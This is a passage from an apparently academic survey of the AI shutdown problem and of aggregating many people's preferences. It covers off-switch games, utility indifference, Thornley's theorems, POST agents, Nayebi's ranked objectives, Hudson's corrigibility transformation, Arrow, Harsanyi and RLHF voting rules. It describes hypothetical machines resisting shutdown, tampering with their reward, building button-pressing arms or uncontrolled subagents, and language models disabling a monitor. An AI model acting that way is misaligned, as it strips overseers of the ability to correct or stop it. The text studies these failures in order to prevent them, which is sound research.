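The approach may help most where the stakes are highest. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to the game's assumptions can remove the incentive to defer, but suggests that behaviour close to deference could still protect people from the worst outcomes. For example, if a plan has a 95% chance of being worth +4 and a 5% chance of being worth −500, rather than −5, acting has an expected value of −21.2. The robot waits for the person's decision if she errs less than about 13% of the time and switches itself off if she errs more often,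 so it never acts on its own. This works only if the robot knows the plan could be disastrous.

### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a machine that may misjudge the value of an action because of a programming mistake. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, in which case the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54.

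The faulty machine is still unsure about θ, but its uncertainty no longer affects what it does, because it prefers the risky action in both cases. It has no reason to obey an order to shut down, whatever it can infer about θ from the order. The typing error and θ = 1 occur together with a probability of 5% and lead to a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose from using the machine, however she gives her orders. The earlier theorems do not apply, because they assume that the machine's beliefs about her reward function are correct.

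Carey compares this with a machine hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal in a way that gives the person no chance to order a shutdown, it will do so.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test that would catch some errors in the machine's model of the person. The machine should follow orders for a trial period, and if its model predicts those orders badly, it should keep obeying permanently. Carey describes a bug that this test would miss. If the machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one, it will predict every order perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

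A machine that relied on uncertainty alone to make it accept shutdown would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reason about all of it without a serious bug. Carey argues that makers should instead want a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine's preferences must also give it no incentive to remove or bypass the module. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference above the machine's task, so that the machine accepts shutdown whether or not it doubts its goal.

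## Designing preferences so that shutdown is accepted

A machine that accepts shutdown only because it is unsure of its goal may stop accepting it once it has learned more. Some researchers have therefore tried to build acceptance into the machine's preferences, so that it would shut down even if it were certain of its goal and the goal were wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this property its name. They require at least four things of a corrigible machine:

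1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds other machines.

Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to make a machine accept shutdown by adding penalties to its utility function, such as one for deception. If the machine would gain from its programmers' false beliefs, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a machine that has no incentive to resist in the first place.

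*Corrigibility* (2015) narrows the problem of making a machine accept correction to the case of a single shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function, possibly flawed, for the machine's normal work and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the machine shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defend this narrow focus, arguing that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down.

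### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from carrying on with its work and 1 from shutting down. If there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, the robot expects 5.5, so it would give up to 4.5 to make sure nobody does. If shutting down were worth 20 instead, the robot would want someone to press the button, and might do something alarming to make that happen. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the robot still expects 10 from carrying on.

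Armstrong's method, *utility indifference*, keeps the two values equal as prospects change. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch between two utility functions that the AI wants to keep in working order but does not want to press or to stop anyone from pressing. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the robot receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

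correction = expected value of carrying on if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press leaves the robot with 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. If it then wins a lottery and expects 50 from carrying on, the correction rises to 49. The robot will therefore give up nothing to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because it gets the same correction whatever it does afterwards.

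This method fails when the robot builds other machines. Suppose the robot is about to write software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take a little extra work, which would lower the robot's utility by 0.1. Without that work, a shutdown would be disastrous because the machinery would keep running.

| Software | Carrying on | Shutting down | Correction | Shutting down, corrected |
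|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot chooses the software that ignores the button because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster, so it has no reason to accept any inconvenience to prevent one. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the inconvenience and however bad the shutdown.

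The robot may also have a reason to press its own shutdown button. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the robot could build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so carrying on without a press would be worth 10. The correction makes a press worth the same, so the robot expects 10 either way and builds the arm. A robot that could not reach its button might plan to do something destructive after any bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

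Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They thought the building site problem was harder because compensating the robot is central to the method. Armstrong's original version avoids that problem but makes the robot act on false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles. Shutdown is also hard to define for a robot partway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the robot running for days.

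### Why an agent that cares about outcomes interferes with the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how general the difficulty is. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. He makes six assumptions about it, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
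- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It likes a higher chance of something it prefers.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

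Thornley's First Theorem states that such an agent will try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. Suppose the agent prefers no press, and the chance of a press is 20% if it leaves the button alone and 5% if it interferes. Interfering raises the chance of the outcome it prefers from 80% to 95%, and the agent has no preference against interfering itself.

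Soares and colleagues had found such incentives in agents that maximise expected utility. The First Theorem covers a wider class of agents, and covers what they do as well as what they have an incentive to do. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes. According to his Third Theorem, a patient agent will give up something now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem for designers, because an agent needs patience to do useful long-term work.

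To be sure an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers must therefore make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley at first found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could similarly change what an agent prefers. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that the agent should not carry on, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had disobeyed them. Once someone has made a request, the assumption about tampering no longer holds for such an agent. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if machines will be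 badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, a claim that needs a separate argument.

He also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

Thorstad is right that the First Theorem does not show how likely machines are to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. His reply is less helpful for designing a shutdown button, because the designer wants the button to work if the machine's respect for people's wishes turns out to be faulty.

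### Caring only about lives of the same length

Thornley later proposed training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent does and everything that happens to it until it shuts down. A POST agent might prefer a short trajectory with two coins to an equally short one with one coin, but it has no preference between any shorter trajectory and any longer one. Since resisting shutdown mainly makes its trajectory longer, the agent lacks the preference that leads to interference in the First Theorem.

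This requires *incomplete* preferences, in which two options may be neither better, worse nor equally good. Suppose the agent compares a long life with three coins to each of the short lives:

1. It has no preference between the long life and the short life with one coin.
2. It has no preference between the long life and the short life with two coins.
3. If it considered the long life exactly as good as each short one, the two short lives would be exactly as good as each other.
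4. But it prefers two coins to one in a short life.
5. So it cannot consider the long life exactly as good as both short lives, and its preferences must have a gap.

No utility function can represent these preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, tried to train such agents in small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. Their reward function discounts the reward for a game length that the agent keeps choosing, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random. They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. *Neutrality* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices among the lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for a 50–50 split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. *Usefulness*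 is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both.

A high Usefulness score can hide a large loss. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. The agent can reach one coin in two steps or two coins in five.

| Agent | How often it postpones the end | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
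|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neutral | Half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect all of them and the neutral agent would average 50.5. If there were ten possible lengths and the longest game held nearly all the coins, the neutral agent would collect about a tenth of them on average.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or stay free, and that either way he would be better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can in a life of each length, but ignores its own influence on the length. Thorstad calls the resulting loss a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. Some of the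 loss is unavoidable, because they were trying not to build an agent that works to prolong its life whenever this would earn it more coins.

Hudson (2025) raises a different problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*. A POST agent treats even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were guaranteed, because the probability of a long life doesn't affect how it compares long lives with one another. It might therefore respond to the order by preparing for the case where it survives, which falls short of accepting shutdown.

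### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi instead gives the machine several separate objectives. To motivate this, he proves that no single stream of rewards can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for the shutdown problem across a class of environments with three features. Shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some disasters give a positive reward by mistake, and the machine can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the highest normal reward.

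Suppose the machine receives a reward of 0.5 per step during a disaster, tampering raises this to 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its expected total reward is then about 5 if it lets the disaster continue, about 27 if it tampers, and roughly zero if it shuts down. The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, which already make shutdown the least rewarding option. It also depends on the machine, unlike Dewey's value learner, valuing whatever reward its signal gives after the tampering.

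Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The machine gets +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses up to 1 for changing how well it could pursue a range of other objectives, which discourages irreversible actions.
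5. **The task.** It gets whatever its ordinary work is worth, within fixed limits.

The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 73 for deference, 43 for access to the switch, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 1 for the task, and the task score ranges from −10 to 10. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 73 = 146 points for deference. Acting could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 20 for the task. It cannot gain anything for access to the switch, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. The machine therefore waits, since acting could gain at most 145 points in total.

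Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in a one-step off-switch game is to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible actions and otherwise do the task as well as possible. Unlike earlier results on the off-switch game, this one holds whatever the person knows and however often she makes mistakes. This is largely because the designer has made waiting worth more than everything that could compete with it. The theorem's contribution is to show that the four safety objectives are compatible in this game and how large the weights must be.

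A real machine would have to learn these objectives, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the combined errors in learning and planning, and extends the guarantee to machines that act over many steps and create other machines. In the one-step result, however, the learning error is the largest error across all possible situations, which tests on a sample of situations cannot measure. He also proves that if attackers can modify the machine in any way, no algorithm can always determine whether the modified machine will ever break the rules.

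Corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome either. A corrigible machine might wait for permission to carry out a plan worth −5 and get it from a careless supervisor, while a machine that is not corrigible might carry out a plan worth +10 without asking. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. Using conditions from *Human Control*, he then shows that his machine does no harm on average if the supervisor stops every plan that she should expect to be worse than a shutdown, and if shutting down at once is not itself harmful on average. The first condition requires a very attentive supervisor.

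Nayebi's weights also work only because the task's value is limited. If the task could be worth 1,000 in the example, the machine would act without waiting. Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, which means that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes instead ranking options the way a dictionary orders words. The machine compares them on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown order.

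Benavoli and colleagues also prove a version of Thornley's result. If the machine's preference about shutting down does not depend on the person's instruction, its utility is a score for the task plus a fixed score for shutdown. A high shutdown score makes it shut down when nobody has asked, and a low one makes it ignore an order to shut down. The preference must therefore depend on the instruction. They say this idea is simple but hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

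The incomplete preferences in their title are the person's, whereas in Thornley's proposal they are the machine's. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. If one answer is kinder and the other more accurate, a person may be unable to rank them. If she must choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes her preferences are complete will infer that she makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her in the off-switch game.

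Soares and colleagues noticed in 2015 that giving obedience absolute priority has a drawback. A machine that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. A machine with a dictionary-style ranking would abandon its task if doing so cut its chance of disobeying from one in a billion to zero.

### Scoring actions as though the machine could refuse

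Hudson's own proposal turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target and must pass a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. It can also make a detour to a button that disables these requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse requests, it makes the detour. If they reward it for accepting them, it loops back over the tile to trigger more. The *corrigibility transformation* avoids both problems in four steps:

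1. Give the robot a way to refuse shutdown and other updates at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for the detour.
2. Score each action by the total reward that the robot would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. Give it this score as soon as it chooses the action, and make it care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

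Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile triggers a request half the time and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first request for an update. He also proves that, if the robot could keep its goal through every update, no other corrigible goal would do better by the original goal's standard. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on the robot having that goal, and that an action's effects don't depend on the robot's goal.

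Like utility indifference, the method makes the robot plan as though a shutdown request would make no difference. But it gives the robot no reason to build the arm that presses the button on tails. The robot calculates the value of building the arm as though it would refuse to shut down, in which case pressing the button has no effect on the coin. Building the arm is therefore worth no more than watching the coin, which is worth 5.

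Hudson adds a penalty for robots that create non-corrigible machines. He assumes that the designers know which actions would create such machines, and acknowledges that fully defining those actions is beyond the scope of his paper.

He tested the basic method in a grid where shutdown requests came through either an authorised or an unauthorised channel. Robots trained on the transformed goal usually disabled only the unauthorised requests, as he intended. Robots that were trained in the ordinary way, rewarded for accepting updates, or hard-coded to accept them almost never behaved this way. In a second grid, a robot picked fruit and could receive an update telling it to leave unripe fruit alone. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting updates did about as well. In a test with language models, describing the transformed goal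 in the prompt cut how often the models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

The method requires designers to give the machine a working way to refuse them, which is uncomfortable. A machine that learned everything except the small bonus would have no reason to accept an update. Disabling the update channel must also leave the machine at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to leave the channel alone. A machine with a bad goal still pursues it until someone intervenes, so it may do serious damage before then.

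In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) awarded Hudson $14,000 from a fund for corrigibility research. Harms called the transformation "perhaps the most clear advance" of the past year, but did not consider any of the year's publications a huge leap in understanding. Hudson warns that a corrigible machine would also accept an update that replaced a beneficial goal with one serving a few people's private interests, so someone must decide who may send updates and which ones they may send.

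## Combining the values of many people

A machine that accepts correction still needs a rule for whose corrections count. Early writers mostly did not address this question. Wiener wrote of the purpose that "we" desire, Good wrote of serving human beings, and Yudkowsky hoped that reflection would make people's wishes cohere. A formal proposal needs a function that takes many people's values and returns one goal.

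Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a household robot that has one free hour.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clean | Cook | Garden |
| Ben | Cook | Garden | Clean |
| Chloe | Garden | Clean | Cook |

Ana and Chloe prefer cleaning to cooking, Ana and Ben prefer cooking to gardening, and Ben and Chloe prefer gardening to cleaning. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle*. No utility function can represent them, because cleaning would need a higher number than cooking, cooking a higher number than gardening, and gardening a higher number than cleaning. If the three vote on two options at a time, with the winner facing the remaining option, whoever sets the order of the votes controls the result. Gardening wins if they first vote between cleaning and cooking, and cleaning wins if they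 first vote between cooking and gardening.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four things, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) set out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*:

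1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. The group ranking is complete and has no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one person's preferences. Majority voting fails the second condition. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax the fourth, which leaves many rules to choose from. In their example, 23 people vote on three options.

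| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest victory (A's over B) and puts B first. The Borda count also violates Arrow's fourth condition. If everyone moved A to the bottom without changing their order of B and C, B would beat C by 36 points to 33.

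Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Ana may hardly care whether the robot cleans or cooks, while Ben may care a great deal. A machine that had learned their utility functions would have more information than their rankings provide.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi starts from utilities, and Critch and Russell (2017) restate it in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for someone else. Suppose each person has a utility function, judges policies by expected utility and agrees with the others about all the probabilities. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

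w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + ...

The proof is easiest to picture with two people. Each policy is a point on a graph, and its coordinates are the two people's expected utilities. Because the machine may choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

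Here are some possible utilities for the household:

| | Clean | Cook | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |

With equal weights the robot cooks, and the cycle disappears. But Chloe's numbers could just as well be 15, 0 and 30, because rescaling her utilities changes none of her choices. The totals would then be 25, 19 and 32, and the robot would garden. Watching the three of them could never show which scale is right. Someone has to judge how much a gain to Chloe matters compared with a gain to Ben, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help with that judgement. A common fix is to give everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

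A sum of utilities also doesn't reflect how they are distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so adding utilities ranks them equally. Multiplying utilities favours the first answer, since with two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

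### When people expect different things

Critch and Russell drop the assumption that people agree about probabilities. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake equally gives each a utility of 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is effectively a bet on the cake's colour.

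A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. With equal weights, for example, splitting the cake is worth 40 in total and giving it all to one person is worth 30, so the robot always splits. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20.

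The shift compounds with each event. Suppose Alice gives each of ten independent events a probability of 60%, Bob gives each 40%, and all ten happen. Her weight is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times his.

Critch and Russell hope that such policies would make rival countries more willing to share a powerful AI than to race to build one. They note that the loser must still be willing to honour the agreement once the bet is settled. I also doubt the bet itself, because the gain exists only in the two forecasts. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. The rule also gives more influence to good forecasters, so someone who was badly wrong about the economy would lose her say over how the machine treats her, even though her forecast had nothing to do with her values.

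### Choices about who will exist

Some decisions affect which people there will be, and here the conflict can arise within one person's values. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, builds on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them shows that four attractive principles lead in a circle. With numbers added, it runs like this:

1. Start with a million people at a welfare level of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding many people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, does not make things worse.
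2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everybody to be at level 2, because this removes the inequality.
3. It is better still for everybody to be at level 3.
4. But the original million at level 100 is at least as good as any population at level 3, however large.

The first population would then be better than itself. No utility function can satisfy all four principles, and Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an exact utility function. Learning the function from people would not avoid the problem, because their judgements about pairs of populations contain the same conflict. A designer could give up one of the principles, as some philosophers do with the fourth, but Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

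He proposes uncertain objectives, which can take two forms. In the first, the machine can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two of the four comparisons must then be undecided, because any three definite ones would determine the fourth. In the second, the machine can assign a probability to each comparison. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more.

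Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful machine with uncertain objectives would not disempower others unless they threatened a wide range of objectives. But the problem of fully updated deference arises here too if the machine averages over the utility functions it considers possible. His proposal therefore depends on a different decision rule, such as asking a person whenever no action is clearly most likely to be best.

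### The voting rule inside human feedback

Developers of language models already combine many people's values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer *y* a reward r(y) and assumes that a labeller prefers *y* to *z* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

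Fitting one set of rewards to many people's preferences treats disagreement as noise around a single correct set. When people really do disagree, the method acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if every answer can have its own reward and every pair counts equally, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately which rule to use, whom to ask and what kind of feedback to collect.

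*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five labellers. Two rank the answers X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two, but X has the highest Borda count, with 7 points to Z's 6, so a fully optimised model always gives answer X. Without Y, which everyone ranks below X, Z would have won. This matters for language models because they produce many variants of the same answer, and the result can depend on which variants are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone must still decide which answers count as similar.

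A practical reward model cannot give each answer its own reward, because it must also score answers that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They prove that the standard ways of fitting such rewards can break two basic requirements:

- If everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
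- If some available reward function agrees with the majority about every pair, the method ranks the answers as that function does.

An example adapted from their proof shows how a preference that no labeller opposes can end up with no weight. Answers A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail and 1, 1 and 0 units of politeness. For 60% of labellers, an answer's value is its detail plus four times its politeness, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about politeness, so they rank them C, B, A. Labellers therefore split 60–40 on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, about 0.27 apart. A reward of about 0.27 per unit of detail produces this spacing with no weight on politeness.

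Now suppose each answer has a near-copy with 0.01 less detail, and C's copy also has 0.005 more politeness. The majority values C's copy 0.01 more than C (−0.01 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.01). The minority also values it 0.01 more, because it has less detail. Everyone prefers C's copy to C, but the fitted model ranks C higher because it still gives politeness almost no weight.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It considers only the answers that a weighted sum could put first without overruling a unanimous preference, picks the one that wins the most majority contests, and then fills the lower places in the same way. They present the rule as a way to compare methods and do not claim that it trains better models. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed the same failure in reward models richer than weighted sums in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment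 under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

### Giving up the single reward

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority about every pair of answers exactly when the majority's preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that if at least three labellers rank the answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This remains true if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits.

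The result is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a cycle among three poor answers rules out a perfect reward function even if a majority prefers a fourth answer to all three. Labellers also agree that many answers are bad, and random rankings do not reflect that agreement.

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no reward. Two models compete to produce the answer people would prefer, and are trained towards an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its policy. In the household example, the equilibrium is to clean, cook or garden with probability one-third each. No other policy wins more than half its comparisons against this mixture. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. Such a winner becomes rare under their random model as the number of answers grows, so they see Nash learning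 as a way to preserve minority views.

In their own example with five labellers, however, Nash learning always gives answer Z, which two of the five rank last. The reward model gives X, which everyone ranks first or second. Nash learning suits a group that wants the majority to prevail, but the reward model may be better for one that wants a compromise.

Neither method measures how strongly people hold their preferences. If each labeller makes one comparison and the votes split evenly, the population may be indifferent or deeply divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

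### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the problem is political. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looked for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. These could be principles that many traditions already support, such as basic human rights, or principles that people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People could also settle the principles by discussion and voting.

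The formal results are useful here mainly because they reveal choices that look like technical details. A company that fits one reward model to everybody's feedback has adopted something close to a Borda count, which is not a neutral choice. A committee that drew up Arrow's four conditions as a charter for fair decisions could learn in advance that it had to drop one, but it could not use the theorems to decide which.

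The veil of ignorance leaves a similar choice open. Suppose someone behind it has an equal chance of being anyone. If they maximise expected utility, they would be indifferent between everyone getting a utility of 2 and half getting 3 while the rest get 1. Someone more concerned about ending up worst off would choose the first. Human rights fit badly with Harsanyi's sum, because enough small gains can outweigh a grave harm to one person. A designer could, however, rank a right above the total, much as Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience above the task.

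Voting on principles brings back the paradoxes of voting. Gabriel accepts that no method is perfect, but he thinks that people's actual endorsement can make a decision legitimate. A machine's prediction of how they would have voted, even if correct, would not provide that legitimacy. Arrow and Harsanyi also start from a fixed list of people, and someone must decide whether it includes children, animals and people not yet born. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that some of those who cannot easily state their preferences might need representatives.

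## The shared assumption that agents and people have utility functions

Harsanyi's theorem adds up people's utility functions, and the robot in an assistance game tries to learn a person's. Most of the other formal proposals also give a utility or reward function to the machine, the person or both. AI researchers mostly took the assumption that people have utility functions from economics. They usually defend the same assumption about machines with a theorem about consistent preferences and an argument that capable machines would have such preferences.

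### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. An agent chooses between lotteries as though it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them as much as the other.
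- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

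The utilities come from the agent's own choices. If the delivery robot's utilities are set at 1 for the customer's door and 0 for the ditch, the depot's utility is the probability of the door in the gamble between door and ditch that the robot likes exactly as much as staying at the depot. Under the original utilities of 10 for the door, 0 for the depot and −20 for the ditch, that probability is 2/3, because 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0.

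### A professor who pays for her own contract

The theorem does not show that any agent has such preferences. The usual reason for expecting them is that an agent without them can lose money and get nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a professor in 1955 and a corrupt dean with three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
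| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

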